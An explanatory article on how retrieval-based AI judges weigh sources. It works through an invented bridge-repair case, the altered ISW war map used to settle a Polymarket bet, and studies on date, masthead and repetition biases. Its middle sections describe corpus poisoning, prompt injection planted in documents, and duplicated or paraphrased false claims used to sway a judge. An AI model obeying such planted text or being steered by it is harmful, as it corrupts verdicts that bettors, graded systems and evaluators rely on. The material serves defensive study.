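# Source credibility and planted documents in retrieval for AI judges

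## What is a retrieval-based judge, and how can its sources mislead it?

A retrieval-based judge is a language model that searches for documents and then scores an answer, a claim or the outcome of an action. Researchers and companies use such judges to check facts, settle forecasts and grade other AI systems, because a model's own memory stops at some date and contains errors. The verdict depends on the documents the search returns, some of which will be careless or out of date. Someone may also have planted a document to get a particular verdict.

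An episode from November 2025 shows the problem, although no AI judge was involved. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, opened a market on whether Russia would capture a street intersection in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the end of 15 November. The market's rules, which the trading-data site Struct reproduces, based the answer on a single source, the online front-line map of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. The answer was "Yes" if any part of the intersection showed red on that map by the deadline.

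Someone with access to the map then turned the intersection red. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, the bet paid out, and by the next morning the red had gone. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War called the change "an unauthorized and unapproved edit" and added that it had never formed part of the institute's assessments. The statement dates the edit to the night of 15 to 16 November, US Eastern time, but 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* has the false advance on the map by the morning of the 15th. The motive is not established, though Responsible Statecraft found that the institute had removed one researcher's name from its website on 18 November. Russian troops had clearly not taken the town, since in late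 December the institute had still seen evidence of them in only 49 percent of it, according to Euromaidan Press's *ISW: Ukraine keeps operating in Myrnohrad*.

People and written rules settled this bet. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes Polymarket's system as "assume correct unless challenged". Somebody posts an answer with a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody else disputes it within a window of two hours to two days. Nobody disputed this one in time, according to the reporter Matthew Gault in Texas Public Radio's *On online prediction markets, people place bets* (2025), so the ruling stood even though the document it matched was wrong. The rules included a clause under which temporary errors in the map "will not be considered", but such a clause only helps if somebody notices the error before the window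 closes.

An AI judge told to read the same map that night would have seen the same red on it. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes AI judges for prediction markets, with the model and its instructions fixed before anyone bets. Hall argues that nobody can bribe a fixed model and that its outputs are hard to edit. But an adversary could still plant stories in the news sources the model reads, which Hall calls "the map-editing problem in a different form".

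### From the question to the verdict

In an invented case, a judge must decide whether a town finished repairing its bridge by 30 June. The crew actually finished on 11 July. The judge's search returns four documents.

| Document | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Council notice | 2 July | One lane is still closed; work should end in the second week of July |
| News story | 14 March | The contractor expects to finish in early June |
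| Blog post | None | A resident saw cars crossing and concludes that the repair is over |
| Planted report | 1 July | In the style of local news: engineers approved the finished repair on 28 June |

A careful clerk would read the notice and rule "not finished". A judge that counted heads would rule "finished", three to one.

The bridge question is short enough to search for as it stands, but a long chatbot answer may contain dozens of claims. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to split each answer into single facts, rewrite each one to make sense alone, and look it up on the web. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) leaves the answer whole and compares it with the documents in one pass, which runs two to four times faster.

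Kota's queries follow a fixed template that asks for the result of the question and then repeats the question word for word. Other judges write their own queries. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that search only when the evidence in hand looks thin, and others in which each result shapes the next check. In the latter, a misleading page can do harm both as evidence and by steering later searches.

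The queries run against a corpus, the collection of documents that the judge can search. The corpus may be a private database, the open web, or something in between. For example, Chen and colleagues use Google to collect up to ten web pages in advance for each training question, and drop any question with fewer than three.

A retriever ranks the corpus against the query, usually in one of two ways. Word matching scores a document by which of the query's words it contains, giving more credit for rare words. The standard formula, BM25, also limits the gain from repeating a word and corrects for the document's length. Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The retriever returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's, even if they share few words with it. Both methods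 measure whether a document is about the question, not whether it is true.

The judge receives only the top few documents. Chen and colleagues pass on eight passages of up to 512 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Kota passes on up to ten sources, each with its title, address, date and some extracts. This material is added to the question in the model's context, the text that the model reads when it rules. If the search keeps ten documents and the council notice ranks eleventh, the model doesn't read it.

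Then the model gives its verdict. For a judge that does no searching, You and colleagues write this step as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the thing to be judged, $C$ is the material supplied with it and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Whoever sets up the evaluation chooses all of $C$. Once the judge searches, part of its evidence comes from the corpus, and anyone who can write to the corpus has some say in it.

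How much a false page can affect the verdict depends on the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues' judge scores an answer 1 if no retrieved passage contradicts it and 0 otherwise. A false page therefore most easily hurts true answers, because a single contradiction that the judge accepts lowers the score to 0. Getting a false answer a score of 1 is harder, because the attacker has to push every contradicting passage out of the top eight or get the judge to overlook any that remain.

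### What people use these judges for

Search and running code are the two most common tools among the 34 tool-using judges whose tools You and colleagues tallied. The most straightforward use of search is fact-checking, where the judge looks for evidence about a claim and rules that the claim is supported or refuted.

Settling forecasts is nearly the same job. Kota points out that a forecaster needs good probabilities about the future, whereas whoever settles the forecast needs to find out whether something already happened. Kota's judges settled 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and the best arrangement got about 83 percent right. Three different models read the same packet of evidence for each question. That was a sensible way to compare their reasoning, but a false document in the packet would have reached all three.

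A third use is scoring another model's answers. Findeis and colleagues tested this on pairs of long factual answers, after adding errors to one answer in each pair. A simple judge built on GPT-4o picked the better answer 63 percent of the time, and 81 percent once it could check facts on the web. With more elaborate instructions, the same model scored 78 percent without search and 80 percent with it. So search can help a good deal, at least on a web where nobody is trying to fool the judge. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not verify what it finds online beyond the model's own judgement. Chen and colleagues, who use their judge's scores to train a model, define their document store as a set of "reliable documents", though the pages in it come from an ordinary web search.

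Finally, a judge may have to rule on the results of an action. If an AI agent reports that it has booked a venue or fixed a website, the judge cannot confirm this from the agent's log alone and has to look at files, databases or live web pages. A retrieval-based judge that rules on what happened in the world is called an outcome judge. The judge in the bridge case is an outcome judge, whether the question came from a bettor or from someone checking on an AI system that managed the repair.

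Outcome judges already produce training data. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast news events and used a second, frozen model to decide from later news which events had happened. They discarded cases that the second model could not settle with high confidence, and treated its remaining mistakes as noise because it never saw the forecasts. That is reasonable for accidental mistakes, which occur in both directions. But a planted document biases judgments in one direction, and a judge misled by it may well be confident, in which case the filter keeps the error.

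### Where a source goes wrong

A document passes through four stages on its way to a verdict, and it can start to mislead at any of them.

*When a document is written*, its author may be mistaken, lying, or describing a plan that later changes. The Myrnohrad error arose at this stage, inside a publisher that people had good reason to trust. The map's provenance, meaning its author, publisher, date and route into the corpus, looked perfect. A judge that gave each source a credibility weight, a number for how much it counts, would presumably have put the map near the top.

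*When it is indexed.* A search engine stores a copy of a page along with a date, and either can be wrong. If a crawler had copied the map during the hours it showed the false advance, the advance would have stayed in that index after the institute removed it from the map. The institute now puts a note on the map while edits are under way and another when they are final, but this helps only if the note is copied along with the map. Judges also filter documents by date. Kota admits only documents published up to one day after a market's resolution date, and a planted page with a false date could pass this filter.

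A planted document can gain an advantage during ranking because the retriever places documents higher when they resemble the query. The planted report on the bridge can repeat the question's wording almost exactly, while the council may have filed its notice under a road number and a lane closure.

When the model reads its sources, it may miss that the March story describes an expectation, or treat the resident's guess as an observation. You and colleagues warn that the result can "appear well supported despite failures in its evidence trace", since a verdict with citations looks the same whether or not the citations are reliable.

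The bridge documents also differ in why they are bad. The blog post is low-quality because the resident saw something real but drew a careless conclusion from it. The March story was accurate when the reporter wrote it but is now outdated. An official source can be outdated too. a16z crypto describes a market on when the US government shutdown would end, which was to pay out according to the website of the government's personnel office. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the office didn't update its site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

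The fourth kind of page in the table is a planted document, which someone writes and places so that a judge will retrieve it and rule the way that person wants. Adding such documents to a corpus to change what a system concludes is called corpus poisoning. Careless and stale pages accumulate without regard to any judge's question, so their errors partly cancel out and better sources often outnumber them. An attacker can instead write for the one question that matters, and can choose a question with few honest sources, such as one about the repair of a small bridge.

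Planted documents come in two forms. The report on the bridge is a planted falsehood, a false claim about the world that a human reader might also believe. The second form, prompt injection, is planted text that gives the model instructions, such as to disregard its other sources or return a certain verdict. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, and may mistake a sentence in a document for a command from its operator. A person who found such a sentence in a news report would think it odd and wouldn't follow it.

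The two need different defences. A filter can in principle catch an injection without knowing anything about bridges, because a news report should not contain orders to its reader. The planted report contains no orders, so a model that ignored every order hidden in a document could still be misled by it. The report's grammar, tone and layout can all match those of honest local news, so the only ways to catch it are to compare it with other evidence or to find out where it came from.

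Two rates help measure the damage from a planted document. Exposure is the share of runs in which the document enters the judge's context. The following rate is the share of exposed runs in which the verdict moves to the document's side, counting only runs that would otherwise have gone against it. Suppose a judge answers the bridge question 100 times, with slightly different searches, and would have ruled "not finished" every time without the planted report. The report enters the context in 40 runs and changes the verdict in 10 of them. Exposure is 40 percent, the following rate is 25 percent, and the attacker has flipped 10 percent of the verdicts.

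Many studies instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. This rate combines exposure with belief, and it also counts questions the system would have got wrong anyway. If an experimenter pastes the planted document straight into the context, exposure is fixed at 100 percent, so the experiment does not measure how often a search would have retrieved the document.

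## How do language models decide which source to believe?

When the documents in a judge's context disagree, the model has to choose which to believe. Researchers usually study this choice by pasting the conflicting documents into the context themselves, so most of the results below concern which documents a model believes, not whether retrieval would have surfaced them.

In the bridge case, a careful clerk would rate the council above an anonymous blog, let that rating affect the ruling, and check that the notice really came from the council. Language models clearly prefer some kinds of source to others, but they apply these preferences unreliably when they answer, and an attacker can reverse the preferences just by repeating a claim. There is very little evidence that models check whether a source is genuine, and in several experiments they followed labels researchers had made up.

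### Relevance, dates and page design

Early work did not show models where a text came from. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built a dataset called ConflictingQA from contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They searched Google for pages on both sides, used two language models to label each page's answer, and kept the 512-token passage closest to the question. The prompt left out web addresses and dates. The version for Meta's Llama 2 model had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

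The model then read one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and answered from those alone. A passage's win rate is the share of such contests in which the answer agreed with it. For a "yes" passage $p$ on question $q$,

$$\mathrm{WR}(p,q) = \frac{1}{|N_q|}\sum_{n \in N_q} \mathbf{1}[f(p,n,q)=\text{yes}],$$

where $N_q$ is the set of opposing "no" passages and $f$ is the model's answer. Each passage met at least five opponents, in both orders, because the order of documents can itself sway a model.

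Passages with embeddings close to the question's won more often for every model except GPT-4. Readability made no difference. Wan and colleagues also edited the passages to test for cause and effect. Adding an opening line that named the question raised the win rate substantially, though the line added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either had no effect or slightly lowered the win rate. A planted page that repeats the question's wording could therefore have an advantage both when the retriever ranks it and when the model reads it.

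Some passages in ConflictingQA only appeared to conflict. For example, two passages about Florida panthers differed because one described the species' decline and the other a later recovery, which a model could not detect without dates.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, restored details such as publication dates. They gave a model two conflicting pages with different dates, then swapped the dates and asked again. Because nothing else had changed, any difference in the answer had to come from the dates. Besides ConflictingQA, they used 125 questions about fictional things, such as a leopard genome project, so that the model would have no prior opinion to rely on.

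GPT-4-turbo favored newer pages. With the current date in the prompt, it answered "no" to 92.8 percent of the invented questions when the "no" page was from 2024 and the "yes" page from 2020, but to only 20.0 percent when the dates were swapped. Without the current date, the figures were 76.0 and 42.4 percent. Preferring newer pages is sensible for a question like the bridge repair, but whoever plants a page can put any date on it.

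The source label had far less effect. Chiang and Lee attributed one page to Wikipedia and the other to WordPress, which mostly hosts personal blogs. Most models gave much the same answers when Chiang and Lee swapped the labels, and when the models explained their reasoning, the swap had no significant effect on any of them. Yet the models picked Wikipedia as more trustworthy when asked directly, and most mentioned the sources in their explanations.

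Page design also affected some models' answers. When Claude 3 Haiku saw only screenshots, it answered "no" 79.2 percent of the time if the "no" page had a proper layout and the "yes" page was plain, and 10.4 percent of the time if the layouts were swapped. In the explanations that Chiang and Lee read, Haiku never mentioned the design. Instead, it misread the plain page or attributed sentences from the other page to it. GPT-4o showed no such pattern, and the effect on the Claude models shrank when they also received the pages' text.

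### Which sources do models prefer?

Later experiments found much stronger effects from source labels. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on coverage of 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the models' choices shifted with the names. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and picked right-leaning articles more often when they carried one of those outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

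Recommending an article is different from ruling on a fact, though, and an outlet's reputation is a fair reason to recommend it. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed image-reading models screenshots of news articles, changing only the masthead, and asked whether each came from a credible news source. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes" over "no" ranged from roughly 99.8 percent for the *New York Times* to 1 percent for the *National Enquirer* (log-odds of +6.32 and −4.59). The ranking mostly followed professional ratings, with a correlation of 0.88 over just eight outlets, but the model overrated the *Daily Mail*. A respected masthead also outweighed warning signs in the article. Because the question was about the source, this is strong evidence that the model prefers some outlets but weaker evidence about how it would rule on a fact.

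In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) came closer to a judge's task. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of a fictional person. The tables' invented sources were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. Both values were equally plausible and both tables had the same format, so only the type of source could favour one table over the other.

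For each of 7,440 pairs, Schuster and colleagues first recorded the model's probability of choosing table A without any sources, $P(A \mid C)$. They then added the sources and recorded it again as $P(A \mid C')$. The source preference is the change,

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C).$$

If a model gives table A a probability of 50 percent without source labels and 65 percent when A is labeled as from a government agency and B as from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The study tested both orders of the tables and averaged the results over the whole set.

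All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when they had the option, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

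Chiang and Lee found a much smaller effect from source labels than Schuster and colleagues did. The studies used different models, but how they measured the effect probably matters too. A shift from 60 to 75 percent in favour of one table counts in full as a source preference but leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged. Full web pages also give a model much more information than the label alone. An AI judge reads pages like these, so the ranking from the tables may overstate how much a source's name would help an honest page.

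### Repetition can beat a better source

The preference for official sources was fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a claim from social media, the least preferred source, and presented that claim in three ways.

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
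| Two accounts, named together above a single table | 6.2 points |

All 13 models favoured the social media claim when the context contained two copies of the table, even if both copies came from the same account. When two accounts shared a single table, the models still favoured the government. The number of copies mattered far more than the number of accounts. An attacker might therefore get a model to favour a false report about the bridge over the council's notice by getting the report into the context twice.

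Real attackers can reword their copies to get past a filter that removes exact duplicates. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared the effects of paraphrases and separate documents, using 1,635 contentious questions and 15,058 web documents. Each model received either separate documents or paraphrases of a single document, all opposing its initial answer. The paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 69.8 percent with paraphrases and 62.9 percent with separate documents. Separate documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more effective as the number grew.

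When the context already held one document on each side, the models changed their answers less often, and extra paraphrases had less influence. In this setting, separate documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, although some smaller models still gave more weight to the paraphrases. This suggests that a judge is better off if its search finds at least one honest page. The protection is only partial, since the tables in Schuster and colleagues' study also disagreed openly and the models still favored the repeated claim.

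A judge's own explanation is a poor guide to which document influenced its answer. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model named the right document for only 26 percent of the questions.

Instructions help somewhat. Schuster and colleagues told the models to consider who supported each claim and to disregard mere repetition. This moved them back towards the better source, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained the bias out of one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the same answers with repetition as the teacher gave without it. If $U$ is a prompt without repetition, $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, and $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the teacher's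 and student's answer probabilities, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big).$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice. A further 200 training steps used the first term alone, to protect the original preferences.

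The researchers trained the student model on claims from newspapers and individuals, then tested it on claims from government agencies and social media users. When one claim came from a government source and the other had no source, the training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

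After training, two accounts with separate tables also had an effect closer to that of two accounts sharing one table. This helps if both accounts come from the same attacker, but if they come from two residents who each looked at the bridge, a judge trained this way might give too little weight to their agreement. The method preserves whatever ranking of sources the model started with, right or wrong, and it requires access to the model's weights. Schuster and colleagues do not know whether it works on ordinary documents.

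### From preference to verdict

The gap between rating a source and acting on the rating persisted in newer models. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Every document had a web address, and the prompt told the model to ignore untrustworthy ones. All the models could identify which sources were better.

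In one task, the only relevant document came from an unreliable source, and the right response was to decline to answer. Every model answered anyway in more than 35 percent of cases, and most repeated the unreliable claim nearly every time. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, did best, led by OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A planted page seems most dangerous to an AI judge when the question is obscure and no other page covers it.

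Models were also more likely to believe unreliable pages that looked like reliable ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from websites known for false news, and inserted a contradictory detail into each pair. The models generally made more mistakes with these pairs than with the invented documents, possibly because both articles in a pair read like news. The planted bridge report, written in the style of local news, would have the same advantage.

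A judge reading real search results often has to sort out conflicting answers. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConfRAG, a benchmark of 1,814 real questions with an average of 9.58 web passages each. The passages contradicted one another on 57.2 percent of the questions, with no attacker involved. ConfRAG tests whether a model can group the passages by answer and cover both the different answers and the reasons behind them. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both fell well short. Noticing a conflict is apparently easier, since the models Naphade examined did so about 90 percent of the time.

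The text being graded can also contain attempts to influence the judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 model judges incorrect solutions to maths problems and added sentences that were meant to persuade the judges but had no bearing on whether the maths was right. Some said that an expert had checked the solution, or that most people agreed with it. Others flattered the judge or appealed to its past decisions.

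The largest average increase among the four judges reported in detail was 8 percent, when the score GPT-3.5-turbo gave on one benchmark rose from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. Claims of expert approval raised the scores it gave on all six benchmarks. Directly telling the one model tested to ignore persuasion only partly reduced the bias, and asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the bias.

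Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but their figures for GPT-4o are more mixed. It gave a higher score in 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark and a lower score in the other 28. Claims that most people agreed lowered the score every time, by between 2.6 and 6.5 percent, so such claims may count against a planted document. However, the experiment did not test retrieved documents, and a report that engineers approved a repair is ordinary evidence, unlike a note about a maths solution.

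### Do models check whether a source is genuine?

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, June 2026) tested something close to this on newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The experiment used workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company kept. One source, an analyst, described a sound method but sometimes reported impossible statistics, such as a 95 percent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent from 2,400 customers. An interval that narrow would require a sample in the millions.

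Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence by how far the model moved from the other sources' average, $m$, towards the analyst's figure, $a$. If the model settles on $e$, the index is

$$SPI = \frac{e-m}{a-m}.$$

An index of 0 means that the model's estimate matched the others', and 1 means that it matched the analyst's. In one thread, the others put customer retention at about 82 percent and the analyst put it at 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow, but still decided to give the analyst significant weight and estimated 52 to 55 percent. An estimate of 55 gives an index of 0.82.

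Opus 4.5 identified the exact flaw every time when it was shown only the customer claim and asked to review the statistics. But in the threads, it questioned the figure in 15.4 percent of its reasoning traces, and it still endorsed the analyst in 65 percent of those. When the analyst was the only dissenter, the index for Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Across the six models tested, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones.

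These averages cover three subjects, including marketing, where most of the models rarely spotted the impossible figure even in isolation. The failure is therefore partly due to a lack of knowledge rather than a failure to use it.

Asking models to check figures had mixed results. Pradhan and Goley report that their prompts made models sceptical of good and bad statistics alike. That fairly describes Sonnet 4.5 but seems too strong for Opus 4.5. When the prompt asked Opus to verify that each source's figures were consistent, the index fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones.

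A model could also check a claim's citation. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in a benchmark of 220,564 prompts. Both kinds of citation raised the hallucination rate in the seven models tested, compared with no citation. The rise was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. This result is hard to interpret, because a model that noticed the fake citation and wrongly rejected the claim as well would also produce errors. The prestige of the cited journal had almost no effect.

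Neither experiment tested whether a document came from the publisher named on it. Other work suggests that the name alone is often enough to sway a model. Models preferred the agencies and newspapers that Schuster and colleagues used, even though these were fictional and had no record for a model to know. Liao and Cao put real mastheads on articles that those outlets had never published. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53 percent under its account name on X, @apfactcheck. If recognition depends this much on how a name is written, an impostor with a similar name could benefit from the outlet's reputation, while the outlet's real account loses some of that benefit.

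These models received only a label and some text, so they could not check the source. A judge with a search tool could look for the planted bridge report on the local paper's site or look up the publisher's background. To find out whether judges do this unprompted, researchers would have to give them the tool, attach false publisher names to some documents and count how often the judges check.

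## What do outdated and low-quality pages do to a verdict?

A genuine document can still mislead a judge. For example, checking the publisher of the March story about the bridge would reveal no problem, but the story is too old to answer a question about the end of June.

### Pages that were right when someone wrote them

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much outdated pages hurt a model that searches. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, picked out the edits that changed a fact, and turned each one into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and a mock search engine that holds both current and old versions of the articles. The tests used 10,000 of the questions. The prompt included the current date, each document's date, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. A right answer scored 1, an admission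 of uncertainty 0, and a wrong answer −1.

The table shows average scores, in percent, when the model read seven passages. One passage always contained the current answer. The other six were on topic but didn't answer the question, except in the last column, where one of them gave the outdated answer.

| Model | No outdated passage | One outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 63.9 |
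| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 | 33.4 |

For the largest model, wrong answers rose from 4.6 to 15.9 percent. Sorting the passages from newest to oldest raised that model's score to 75.1 but lowered Qwen's to −2.8, which means Qwen gave more wrong answers than right ones. With the passages sorted from oldest to newest, the largest model scored 51.2 and Qwen scored 44.0. An operator who changes the model behind a judge may therefore also have to change the order of its documents.

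The search engine did little to keep old versions out. When it ranked by words alone, an outdated document reached the top five for 88 percent of questions and a current one for 87 percent. Ranking older documents lower cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five to 50 percent, but it also cut the share with a current one to 70 percent. The old and new versions came from the same article and were nearly identical, so they were probably harder to tell apart than a March news story and a July council notice would be.

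Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, looked at questions that the model could already answer. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine. If $E$ is the set of questions that a model answers correctly without documents, the poisoning rate is the share it gets wrong after reading one outdated document:

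$$P = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(q_i, d_i) \neq y_i^*].$$

Here $d_i$ is the outdated document for question $q_i$, $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, and $y_i^*$ is the current answer. This measure is close to a following rate with exposure fixed at 100 percent.

With no instruction about how to treat the document, the rate was 30 percent for a Llama model and 37 percent for a Qwen model. When the prompt told them to follow the document over their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5, a newer model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Four open models followed matching up-to-date documents 97 to 100 percent of the time, so they could use a document but often failed to detect when it no longer applied. This is a problem for anyone who runs a judge, because the purpose of searching is to correct the model's old knowledge, which makes it natural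 to instruct the model to trust documents over memory.

### Why dates are hard to use

Putting a date on each document may not be enough to stop models from relying on outdated ones. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the question was asked, so that the document applied the first time or the second but not both. The models' answers changed only slightly. But when the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the statement was a sentence or a small table.

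Dates had a much larger effect in Chiang and Lee's experiment, but there the model had two dates to compare. A model with one old page has to infer whether the page is out of date, and news stories rarely indicate how long their information will stay current.

A page's date may also be wrong. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each question opened. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41 percent, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 percent. All these figures are approximate, because a language model graded the pages and matched human labels on 76 percent of a sample of 134.

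Some of the pages had changed since publication. A missile-tracking page from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it included a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the page's own date would not have caught the change. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a search engine may use present-day knowledge to rank old pages, which can bias the selection even if every page is unchanged.

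Google's results were less likely to contain material from after the cutoff when the cutoff was more recent. The share that did fell from 46 percent for 2021 cutoffs to 27 percent for 2025 cutoffs, presumably because the pages had had less time to change. A judge that rules soon after an event should therefore see fewer such pages.

El Lahib and colleagues were concerned with forecasters getting the answer too early. A judge is supposed to have the answer, so it can use later material. But it still has to work out when each statement was true, which is hard when a page mixes text from several years under one date.

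Ranking documents by both relevance and recency helps if the dates are right. Ahmed and colleagues found that it cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but the gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list. A recent page also doesn't help if it lacks the answer. *FRESCO* (2026), a benchmark for ranking systems, therefore mixes current passages that don't answer the question with outdated ones that seem to answer it.

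### How old pages mislead an outcome judge

Under Kota's date rule, the cutoff in the bridge case would be 1 July, one day after the deadline. The rule would exclude the council's notice, dated 2 July, which is the only document that describes the work as unfinished. It would still admit the March story and the planted report.

A later cutoff creates a different problem. The crew finished on 11 July. If a council clerk then changed the notice to "repair complete" but left the old date at the top, the page would be official and true. A judge would see a completed repair described in a notice dated two days after the deadline, and might well conclude that the crew had finished on time. Choosing the newest page wouldn't help, because any accurate page from August will describe a finished bridge. The best evidence is whatever describes the bridge as it was on 30 June, because the question is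 about that day.

The March story is also weak evidence because it describes a plan. It is evidence that on 14 March the contractor expected to finish in early June. That makes it somewhat more likely that the repair was done by the end of June, but repairs often run late, and the story can't show whether this one did. A judge that overlooks the word "expects" will misread the story as a report that the crew finished in early June.

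An AI system might correctly answer that the crew finished on 11 July. If the judge treated the March plan as fact, it would find a contradiction and score the answer 0 under Chen and colleagues' scoring rule.

Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues measured how often models make this mistake, because their questions concern facts that changed rather than plans that were delayed. The success of explicit expiry dates with large models suggests that, before ruling, the judge could write down the date each statement describes and whether its author saw the event or only expected it.

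### When is searching worse than not searching?

Web search improved the accuracy of the simple judge that Findeis and colleagues tested. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result with a poorer corpus. Its benchmark, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact reduced to true or false. The corpus is 16,331 documents from Reddit discussions, which the researchers found by searching for each claim's keywords.

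Eight models judged the claims first from memory and then with the one or five posts closest in meaning to each claim. The prompt warned that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. All eight models were less accurate with posts. One post lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.8 percentage points, and five posts lowered it by 0.5 to 12.2 points. The largest fall was for DeepSeek R1, from 70.0 to 57.8 percent with five posts. Searching for five posts also returned misleading ones more often, for 44.8 percent of claims compared with 21.3 percent when searching for one.

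When the models read only misleading posts, they all scored below 50 percent, worse than a coin toss. This is partly because Zeng and colleagues labelled a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely agreed with the labels on a sample, so they aren't specific to GPT-4. The finding that ordinary retrieval lowers accuracy doesn't depend on the labels.

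Some of the errors resemble those in the bridge case. In one example, a model treated a Reddit user's opinion as a fact, much as a judge might treat the resident's guess that the repair was over. In another, the model treated a claim about 2010 and a post about the start of the pandemic as contradictory. People seem to handle such documents better. In a small test with 64 claims, two people with little knowledge of politics became more accurate after reading the documents, and two experts stayed about as accurate.

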